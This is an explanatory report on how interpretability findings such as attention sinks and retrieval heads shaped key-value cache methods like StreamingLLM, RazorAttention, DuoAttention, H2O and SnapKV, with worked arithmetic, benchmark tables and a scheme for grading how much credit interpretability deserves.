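# How interpretability findings have improved model architectures, training and efficiency

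## Transformer internals and what counts as a contribution from interpretability

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies why neural networks produce the outputs they do, often by examining the numbers inside a trained network. Researchers who did this with language models, which predict text one piece at a time, found some odd patterns. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first piece of the text, whatever it is. A few internal numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest. Some heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and in some models whole layers can be removed with little loss in performance. Engineers have since used, or claim to have used, observations like these to run models more efficiently, make them smaller to store and train them better.

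Some of these observations deserve much more credit than others. To judge them, a reader needs a rule for assigning credit and a knowledge of the main parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes something and adds the result on. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for layer l as

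h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the token's vector, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its feed-forward block. The running vector h is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

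Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Each head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what a token has on offer, and the value is what the head passes along if the two match. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a key, the head computes

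softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In this example, an attention head updates "cat" in the three-token sequence "the", "grey", "cat". The figures are invented. Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2, and the query of "cat" is (1, 1, 0, 0). Each value has only two numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
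| grey | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

Softmax raises e to each score, giving 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The head's output for "cat" is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), which is (0.33, 0.76). Most of it comes from "grey". A final matrix maps this output back to the width of the residual stream, where the outputs of all the layer's heads add up.

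Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one. Lowering every score in the table by 100 would leave the weights unchanged, so no set of scores can represent "nothing here is relevant". Even when no token is relevant, a head must still put its weight somewhere. This is part of the background to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a lot of attention but carry little information.

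The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the columns of the first matrix as pattern detectors and the rows of the second as the vectors that each detector adds to the stream when it fires.

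Modern models also normalize the vector before each attention or feed-forward block to keep training stable. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Ferrando and colleagues note is used in the Llama 2 models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, one very large number shrinks all the others. For example, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 100) into roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2) before the learned scale. The block receives this normalized copy, while the residual stream keeps its raw size, so very large values can persist in it from layer to layer.

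When a language model generates text, attention for each new token uses the keys and values of every earlier token. These never change, because in this kind of model a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The serving software therefore stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

The cache grows by the same amount with every token. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value, one token adds 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 numbers, or about 262,000. At 16 bits each, that is half a megabyte, so the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes. Such a model has roughly seven billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache becomes larger than the weights at around 27,000 tokens. The model also compares each new query with every stored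 key, so each step gets slower as the text gets longer.

### How researchers look inside

The oldest tool is the attention map, which shows the weights in the fifth column of the table for every pair of tokens. It is easy to compute and read, but it can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weight alone doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies. If the value of "grey" had been (0, 0.01), that token would still have received two thirds of the attention but contributed almost nothing. Activation statistics are just as simple. Researchers run many texts through the model, record the internal numbers, and look at which dimensions or tokens stand out.

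Neither method shows that a component affects the model's output, so researchers intervene. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution in the middle of a run and observe how the output changes. The result depends on what replaces that contribution. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, so the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the head. Replacing the head's output with its average over many texts is less disruptive, but the average can also be unnatural. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre, a point the model never produces. Resampling avoids this by using the activation from a run on another, similar text.

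Ablation finds components that are necessary for a behaviour. To look for sufficient ones, a researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", then on a corrupted prompt about Italy, and copies one component's activation from the France run into the Italy run. If the model then predicts "Paris", the component carried much of the information the answer depended on.

Researchers can also read a model's intermediate layers. The logit lens, which the anonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the model had stopped there. This often shows a guess that improves layer by layer, but it does not always work. In BLOOM, the top guess in more than half of the early layers is often just the input token, and later researchers trained small translation matrices for each layer to fix this.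 In a related method, probing, researchers train a simple classifier on the activations to see whether they encode, say, a word's part of speech. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

Circuit analysis combines these tools to find which components work together on a task and what each does. The standard example is GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched one connection at a time and found 26 attention heads that matter for this task. Some of these heads copy names. When the researchers fed such a head a name, that name was among its five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

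### Narrow and broad senses

Researchers disagree about whether all of this work counts as interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from methods that highlight the important pixels of an input. Researchers have since used the term more broadly. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses, two of them technical. The narrow technical use covers work that finds causal mechanisms linking input to output through the network's intermediate representations, and the broad one covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations. The other two uses are cultural and depend more on who wrote a paper than on its content.

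*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly narrow definition, reserving the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanisms by which a network generalizes. It divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is stricter. To qualify, an explanation must concern the network and not the system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that statistical correlations do not meet the causal requirement. Rai and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly adopt the broad sense. The border is also vague in practice.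 The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, which is now often called mechanistic but existed well before the label.

Researchers disagree even about the textbook case, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it under the narrow sense because it describes a causal mechanism. But they say it fails the stricter requirement of a complete path from input to output, because it does not explain how the model recognizes a repeating pattern or how the copied token becomes the prediction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists the same circuit as end-to-end in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

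All four observations from the opening paragraph are interpretability findings in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, the copying heads still count. The attention on the first token, as first seen on an attention map, is a pattern rather than a mechanism, so it does not count, and the same is true of the oversized activations. Removable layers are harder to classify, since deleting a layer is a causal intervention but does not show how the layer works. In the strictest sense, possibly none of the four counts. People who disagree about whether interpretability has given engineers a lot or almost nothing may therefore agree on every fact.

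The broad sense is more useful for tracing engineering history, because a plain measurement can change a design just as well as a full account of a mechanism can. In this report, an interpretability finding is any result about what happens inside a trained network, in its activations, attention patterns or weights. Results about outputs alone do not count. Engineers plotted activations long before anyone called it interpretability, so a broad definition can credit the field with ordinary debugging. This is one reason to ask how the finding and the method were connected in each case, not just whether both existed.

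### Four grades of credit

The strongest connection between a finding and a method is *direct use*, where someone builds the method on an existing finding. In *stated inspiration*, the designers name a finding as a source of the idea, but the method would work the same if the finding were wrong. In *later explanation*, the method comes first, usually by trial and error, and the study of internals then shows why it works. In *independent arrival*, engineers reach the same design without the finding. These grades matter for the dispute over whether interpretability has made models more capable, because the two sides can disagree about which of them count as contributions.

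Four kinds of evidence separate the grades, and each has weak spots.

The order of publication is the easiest criterion to check. A method published before a finding cannot have used it, unless the method's designers had already made the finding themselves without publishing it. That does happen, since companies do not publish everything they know, so publication dates only show what outsiders could have read.

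Another sign of a contribution is what model designers cite and what they cite it for, though a citation in an introduction is weak evidence. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, centred on two leading conferences on language processing. It found that other researchers cite the influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic "highly influential" label, though they often cited such work. However, among papers outside the field that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over 33% proposed a new method. These counts are an imperfect measure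 of the influence of work on transformer internals, because they include studies of model behaviour that don't examine internals and omit the machine-learning conferences and blogs where much of the work on internals appeared.

The third test is dependence, or whether the method still makes sense when the finding is removed from its description. A rule that always keeps the first few tokens in the cache looks arbitrary unless one knows that attention heads put much of their weight on those tokens. If designers mention a finding but then choose among variants by benchmark score, their architecture does not need the finding to be true. This test is the best way to tell direct use from stated inspiration, and it requires a close reading of the method.

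The last test is whether another team reached the same design without the finding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as enabled by interpretability only if it "would not have been taken otherwise". That is the right criterion, but nobody can rerun history to apply it, and the closest thing to a control group is a second team that arrived at the design independently. A first team that used the finding still deserves credit for doing so, but the second team's work suggests that the field would have had the design anyway, perhaps a little later. Grades therefore apply to a method and its makers, so the same finding can be graded as direct use for one method and independent arrival for another.

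Claims by third parties are the least trusted. For example, Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, a well-known alternative to attention. They did not build Mamba, so whether the claim is true depends on what Mamba's designers wrote and did.

Interpretability can also deserve credit for a method's idea even when the gain is small, since a method can rest entirely on an interpretability finding and still do no better than a simpler one. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability methods are often compared only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They point to AxBench, a benchmark of methods for steering a model's behaviour, where prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability tools. Such comparisons often use perplexity and matched baselines. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower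 is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A matched baseline is a model or method with the same size, data and computing budget that differs only in the change under test.

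## Running a trained model on endless text: attention sinks

In a long conversation, a chatbot's key-value cache grows with every token, and its predictions get much worse once the text is longer than any sequence it was trained on. That length is about 4,000 tokens for Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. To keep such a model running for days, the serving software needs a cache of fixed size and a rule for which tokens to keep in it.

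Window attention keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache. Whenever a new token arrives, the software drops the oldest, so memory use and time per token stay constant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested it on a book of 65,000 tokens using Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, and a cache of 1,024 tokens. The perplexity was 5,158, so high that the model generates nonsense.

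A lack of context can't explain window attention's high perplexity. The researchers also tried recomputation, in which the model discards the cache for every new token and reprocesses the most recent text from scratch. This method uses no more old text than window attention does, yet its perplexity on the same book was 5.43. It is slow because the model must reprocess the whole window for each new token.

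### Why the window fails

Perplexity jumps when the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens leave it. Guangxuan Xiao, the first author, recalls in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (August 2025) that this puzzled him, because the first tokens of a text are often just a start marker or a word like "the". He then looked at the attention patterns inside Llama 2. Averaged over 256 short sentences, the scores in the bottom two layers were highest for nearby tokens, but in the layers above them the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao named such tokens attention sinks, after the graph theory term for a node with no outgoing connections.

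In widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads, according to a measurement cited in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

Evicting the sink matters because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.80 on the sink and 0.05 on each of four other tokens. Once the sink is gone, the other four weights keep their proportions, so each rises to 0.25, five times the weight the head learned to give it. If the sink added little to the head's output, the output is now about five times too large. This happens in most heads of most layers at once, and the errors compound.

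If the sink holds a share s of the attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − s), which is a factor of 50 when s is 0.98. Dropping one of the ordinary tokens in the example would raise the other weights by only about 5%, so the software can keep dropping old tokens without trouble as long as it keeps the sink.

The first tokens could matter because of their meaning or because of their position. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks and keeping those in the cache along with the 1,020 most recent tokens. Perplexity was 5.60, against 5.40 with the original four tokens, so the content hardly mattered. This also helps explain why recomputation worked well. A model that processes the window from scratch treats it as a new text, and whichever token comes first becomes the sink.

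Xiao and colleagues think that heads use the first tokens for this purpose because every later token can attend to them, while fewer tokens can attend to one in the middle. Other researchers have since proposed different reasons, which a later section compares.

### The separator tokens in BERT

Researchers had seen something similar four years earlier in BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once instead of generating text. Its input contains separator tokens that mark the end of each piece of text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT and recorded the attention of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, they would get about 1/64 of it, because a separator appears twice in a segment of 128 tokens.

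Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, because specialized heads attended to separators when their specialty didn't apply. In one head, for example, the direct objects of verbs attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. Another possible explanation was that separators gather information about the whole segment for other heads to read. Separators would then attend broadly across the segment, but Clark and colleagues found that they put over 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

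They also measured how much BERT's prediction error would change if a given attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, slightly changing the weights on the separators has very little effect on the error. Another analysis, described in the review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), found that the separators and other special tokens look much less important when one also accounts for the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

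These results support the assumption in the arithmetic above that a sink adds little to a head's output, though they come from BERT, a different kind of model, and may not carry over. They didn't affect caching at the time because BERT processes its whole input at once, so no software evicted a separator and nobody saw the effect of doing so. Xiao and colleagues didn't cite Clark's paper in 2023, but Xiao's 2025 account quotes it as an earlier observation of the same phenomenon.

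### The StreamingLLM procedure

If the model breaks when it loses its sinks, the simplest fix is to keep them. Xiao and colleagues do this with a method called StreamingLLM, which needs no retraining and works as follows.

1. Reserve a few slots of the cache, four by default, for the first tokens of the text. Never evict them.
2. Use the other slots for the tokens that follow. When the cache is full and a new token arrives, evict the oldest token outside the reserved slots.
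3. Number the tokens by their place in the cache instead of their place in the text.
4. Compute attention for the new token over everything in the cache, store its key and value, and continue with the next one.

The method doesn't work without the third step, which renumbers the tokens' positions. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9, StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens the positions 0 to 7. If it kept their original positions, the gap between the sinks and the recent text would widen with every token and soon exceed any distance that occurred in training.

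How the software renumbers tokens depends on how the model represents position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. For these models, the software stores the unrotated keys and rotates them at each step according to their current places in the cache. Other models use ALiBi, which lowers a score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. For these, the software computes the distance within the cache. Xiao and colleagues designed the method for models with relative position schemes like these two, and it does not carry over directly to models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

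On the 65,000-token book, StreamingLLM had a perplexity of 5.40, about the same as recomputation. The researchers then joined the 100 books of a standard test set into one text and ran it through models from four families (Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and Pythia), with about 3 to 70 billion weights. Perplexity stayed stable for more than 4 million tokens, apart from fluctuations at the boundaries between books. The Llama 2 models used a cache of 2,048 tokens and the others used 1,024. For Llama-2-7B, a cache of 2,048 tokens takes roughly one gigabyte, while a full cache for 4 million tokens would take about two terabytes.

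StreamingLLM was up to 22.2× faster per token than recomputation on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The gain grows with cache size, because the time per token rises linearly under StreamingLLM and quadratically under recomputation. Some of the gain comes from the choice of baseline, since recomputing the window for every token is the least efficient way to do it. A server that rebuilt its cache once every few hundred tokens would already avoid most of that computation. StreamingLLM is no faster than plain window attention, but unlike window attention it keeps the model working.

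### How many sinks and how large a window

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of reserved tokens while keeping the total cache size fixed, at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models. The table shows perplexity over 400,000 tokens of the same books.

| Model | No sinks | 1 sink | 2 sinks | 4 sinks | 8 sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
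| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

In the researchers' table, only Llama-2-7B needs more than two sink tokens. The other three models recover completely with one, although the researchers conclude that one or two are not enough and that four generally are. The damage from losing the sinks also varies a lot. Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B become useless, but Falcon-7B's perplexity rises by only about half, so the total collapse on the 65,000-token book does not happen to every model.

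Xiao and colleagues suspect that models need several sinks when their training texts don't all begin with the same token. Meta put a start marker at the beginning of each paragraph for Llama 2, but did so before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token of each chunk was mostly random. According to the researchers, the other model families also lacked a consistent first token, yet they work with one sink, so this can't be the whole explanation. The idea led the team to train small models with a dedicated sink token.

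A larger window doesn't always help. With four sinks, Llama-2-7B's perplexity improved from 9.73 with 508 recent tokens to 9.08 with 2,044, then worsened to 9.59 with 4,092. MPT-7B's worsened steadily, from 14.12 with 252 recent tokens to 14.99 with 2,044. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't make full use of their context. The best window therefore has to be measured, and may be smaller than the largest one that fits in memory.

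### Unbounded length without long memory

A model can process 4 million tokens without remembering them all, because it can't look up a token once it has left the cache. The vectors of later tokens may keep a faint trace of the older text, since the model computed them while that text was still in the cache, but the model can't go back to find a specific name or number. With 1,024 cache slots, a chatbot can look up roughly the last 750 English words. If users give their names at the start of a chat and ask for them an hour later, the model will have to guess.

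StreamingLLM also eventually evicts all but the first four tokens of any instructions that a developer puts at the beginning of a chat. The developer could reserve enough slots to keep all the instructions, but a cache of fixed size would then have fewer slots for the conversation.

The tests that Xiao and colleagues ran on chat models fit within these limits. In one, they joined all the questions of ARC, a set of school science questions, into a continuous stream. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% of the easier questions correctly with StreamingLLM, about the same as the 91.29% when it got each question separately. With plain window attention it got 0.12%. But each question stands alone, so the model never needed to use earlier questions or answers.

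The researchers designed the second test, StreamEval, to be closer to real use. They asked a question after every 10 lines of new information, and the answer was always 20 lines back. Accuracy stayed reasonable up to nearly 120,000 tokens, but the test was again designed so that the answer was still in the cache. Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not extend a model's context. A longer memory requires a larger window, and they showed that StreamingLLM also works with two models that other teams had adapted to contexts of 32,000 tokens.

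### Uptake in software

Software projects adopted the method quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its Extension for Transformers by October 2023, within weeks of the paper. Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, followed in December. Days later, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI showed endless text generation running on an iPhone. In January 2024, NVIDIA added StreamingLLM to TensorRT-LLM, its library for running language models on its own chips. A program hobbyists use to run models locally also includes an experimental "streamingllm" option, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Hack Liberty. The option avoids reprocessing the whole prompt when a chat reaches the context limit and an old message must be removed.

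Hugging Face and NVIDIA have since reduced their support. The Hugging Face developer gante (2025), in *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo*, removed the officially deprecated sink cache from the main library, and colleagues merged the change on 2 June 2025. People can still download the code separately and use it with a model, but it gets little attention. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *sink_cache* page showed one contributor and five commits, the latest four months old. The mechanism was therefore already an optional add-on when MIT HAN Lab wrote in August 2025 that it "is now in HuggingFace".

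NVIDIA's support for StreamingLLM seems to be ending less visibly. The *Release Notes* for its TensorRT-LLM library list StreamingLLM support for Llama models in version 0.8.0 and a simple setting to turn it on in version 0.9.0, but don't mention it again up to version 1.2. When NVIDIA added the feature, TensorRT-LLM ran models through an engine based on TensorRT, NVIDIA's older tool for optimizing neural networks. An alternative based on PyTorch, the most common framework for building such networks, appeared in version 0.17 and became the default in 1.0. The July 2026 notes for a pre-release of version 1.3 list the removal of the old engine's code, tests and examples. They don't mention StreamingLLM, but support written for the old engine probably won't survive unless NVIDIA rebuilds it for the new one. Version 1.2.1, which NVIDIA released in April 2026, predates the removal.

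A plausible reason for the decline is that newer models accept much longer texts, so fewer conversations exceed their limit. When one does, users probably want the model to remember more than the last few pages. The idea has lasted longer in model design, where OpenAI built a substitute for the sink into the attention heads of its gpt-oss models.

### Grading the credit

StreamingLLM is a case of direct use, because Xiao and colleagues identified the sinks first and built the method around them.

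An engineer could have found the same method without looking inside the model. Perplexity jumped exactly when the first tokens left the cache, which already suggested that they mattered, and putting them back would have made it recover. The attention maps provided an explanation, and with it a reason to expect that a few tokens would be enough whatever they contained. Although the method runs on 4 million tokens, it makes the model no better at predicting text. It matches the quality of recomputation with much less compute.

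The libraries that added StreamingLLM also count as direct use, because they implemented the published algorithm. Hugging Face's redesign of how Transformers handles caches is closer to stated inspiration. Its developers wrote in a commit message, displayed by the code viewer SemanticDiff, that the new design should make attention sinks easy to implement, but a general interface for caches would be just as useful if sinks did not exist. The 2025 change removed only the sink cache and left this interface in place.

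## Shrinking the key-value cache by what each head does

StreamingLLM saves memory by discarding the keys and values of all but the last few pages. If a user uploads a long contract and asks about a clause on page 3, the model no longer has the keys and values it needs to answer. But *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) puts the full cache of the open model Llama-3-8B at 137 GB for a million tokens, more than an 80 GB graphics card can hold. Engineers therefore want to discard most of the cache without losing facts from far back in the text. The cache has a separate entry for every head and every token, so they can choose which tokens to keep or which heads keep them.

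### Heads that copy from far back

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch facts from a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

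As the model wrote its answer, the researchers recorded which token each head attended to most. A head scored a hit if that token was inside the needle and matched the token the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it hits, averaged over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

Across four families of open models, between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base model, with a correlation above 0.8, but the correlation between families was below 0.1. An engineer could therefore reuse a list of retrieval heads for a model's fine-tuned versions but would need a new list for each family.

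The score measures only whether a head attends to the right place, so the researchers also ablated heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads (about 5% of the total) pushed every model's needle score below 50, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. The models still wrote fluently but gave wrong answers, such as advice to go to the beach. In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, and masking retrieval heads lowered its score by up to 23.1%. Masking them made little difference to direct answers to general-knowledge and maths questions, but it made step-by-step reasoning worse, because the model then had to refer back to the question.

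Wu and colleagues suggested that engineers might be able to discard most of the cache of the other heads. They didn't try it.

### Two ways to split the heads

Researchers at Huawei did, three months later. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, use a test that needs no real text.

1. Generate 2,500 random tokens, repeat them four times, and run the result through the model.
2. Give each head an induction score, which is its attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and an echo score, which is its attention to that earlier occurrence itself.
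3. Keep the full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores.
4. For every other head, keep the first four tokens as sinks and the most recent fifth of the text, but at least 4,000 tokens.
5. Average the keys and values that these heads lose into a single "compensation token", which counts in the softmax as many times as the number of tokens it replaces.

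For texts of 20,000 tokens or more, this keeps 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32% of the cache. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the 4,000-token minimum raises that to 49%.

The rule protects about three times as many heads as Wu's threshold would. On the needle test, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 87.05% with its full cache, 86.59% when the researchers protected 14% of heads for induction, and 69.54% when they protected only 5%, so heads with weak scores evidently still do some of the retrieving. The choice of heads also matters. In a question-answering test where unprotected heads kept only the latest 4,000 tokens, the model scored 46.94% with the full cache, 45.48% with retrieval heads protected, and 40.7% with random heads protected, which was no better than protecting none.

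For models with ALiBi's distance penalty, Tang and colleagues need no test input. Normalization limits how large a query-key score can get, so beyond some distance the penalty must outweigh the score, and they calculate that distance for each head from its weights. Their proof omits the case where a token's score with itself is negative, so the safe distance could be up to about twice what they calculate.

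DuoAttention finds the heads by training instead, and the procedure goes like this.

1. Give each head a gate α, starting at 1, and replace its output by α × (output with the full cache) + (1 − α) × (output with only sinks and recent tokens).
2. Hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and have the model recite them.
3. Adjust the gates, and nothing else in the model, so that its final hidden states on the passkeys stay close to those of the original. A penalty on the sum of the gates pushes them towards zero.
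4. After 2,000 training steps, keep the full cache for the heads with the highest gates, up to a chosen share. Give the others 64 sink tokens and the 256 most recent ones.

The training takes several hours on eight graphics cards. Xiao and colleagues define a retrieval head by how the model's output changes when the head loses its long cache. In their comparison on Mistral-7B, choosing heads this way preserved passkey recall much better than choosing them from attention patterns.

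### How much memory this saves

Suppose a share r of the heads keeps the full cache of N tokens and the others keep w tokens. The cache then shrinks to a fraction r + (1 − r) × w/N of its original size. If N is 100,000, a quarter of the heads keep the full cache and the rest keep 512 tokens, the fraction is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.00512, or about 25.4%. For the seven-billion-weight model in the first section, the cache falls from 52 GB to 13 GB.

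The window accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of the 25.4%, so shortening it would save almost nothing. Keeping a full cache for fewer heads would save much more. If 5% of heads were enough, the cache would shrink to 5.5% of its full size. Either way, the cache would still grow with the length of the text, unlike StreamingLLM's.

In DuoAttention's tests, keeping a full cache for a quarter of the heads cut Llama-2-7B's memory use by up to 2.55×, less than the 4× the formula suggests, and made text generation up to 2.18× faster. The memory saving is probably smaller because the measurement includes the model's weights. Adding 14 GB of weights to both sides of the example gives 66 GB against 27 GB, a factor of 2.4. DuoAttention also fitted 3.3 million tokens for Llama-3-8B on one 80 GB GPU, partly by storing the cache in 4 bits and the weights in 8.

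### Ranking tokens by the attention they receive

Other methods choose which tokens to keep. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) measured attention in OPT, an open model from Meta, and found that over 95% of the weights in almost every layer were below one percent of the largest weight in their row. A small set of "heavy hitter" tokens received most of the attention over time, and masking them caused accuracy to collapse. The method keeps a running total of the attention each token receives and, when the cache is full, evicts the token with the lowest total, while protecting recent tokens. With a cache 20% of the full size, it processed up to 29× more text per second than two standard serving systems. The gain over FlexGen was up to 3×, which is the fairer comparison because H2O was built on FlexGen.

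H2O ranks tokens by a running total of the attention they have received, which reflects what the model has needed so far. When Tang and colleagues added two off-topic sentences to an 8,000-token document and asked about each, H2O had already discarded both.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *SnapKV* by using the question to choose which positions to keep. They noticed that the last tokens of a prompt attend to much the same positions as the model does while it writes the answer. SnapKV adds up the attention from those last tokens, separately for each head, and keeps the positions with the highest totals along with their neighbours. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, it generated text 3.6× faster and used memory 8.2× more efficiently. With only 1,024 positions kept, a model with seven billion weights found a hidden sentence in texts of up to 140,000 tokens, and did only slightly worse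 up to 380,000.

However, the selection is tailored to one question, and Li and colleagues themselves found that different questions about the same document make different positions important. In the Huawei example, SnapKV answered the first question but failed the second. *SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem on 931 sessions averaging five questions each. Methods that drop tokens did well on the first question but lost accuracy on later ones.

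### Accuracy, and the tasks that suffer

The table shows average scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks used to test both head-splitting methods. RazorAttention ran with the settings above, and DuoAttention kept half the cache for Llama-3-8B and a quarter for Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Head-splitting method | Full cache | Head-splitting | H2O | StreamingLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
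| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | RazorAttention | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 | 17.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | RazorAttention | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 | 22.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, long-context version | DuoAttention | 40.08 | 40.21 | 35.76 | 32.26 |
| Llama-2-7B, long-context version | DuoAttention | 37.52 | 34.49 | 26.84 | 27.80 |

Head-splitting does best in every row, although H2O is less than two points behind in the Huawei tests. The DuoAttention team had to modify H2O to run it on long texts, so that baseline is not quite the original. Neither team compared its method with SnapKV.

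The last row doesn't show some large losses. On Llama-2-7B, DuoAttention's score for summarizing chat dialogues fell from 42.10 to 33.10, below the scores of both H2O and StreamingLLM. Its score on questions about scientific papers fell from 33.23 to 26.59. The score on a trivia test barely changed, at 86.15 against 86.21. The gates were trained on passkeys, so a head that matters for summarizing but not for reciting passkeys would look dispensable.

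*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) raises the same concern about Wu's score, which counts only word-for-word copying and so misses heads that retrieve information in other forms. It recommends combining several detectors and checking that a compressed model can still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, but reports no compression experiment.

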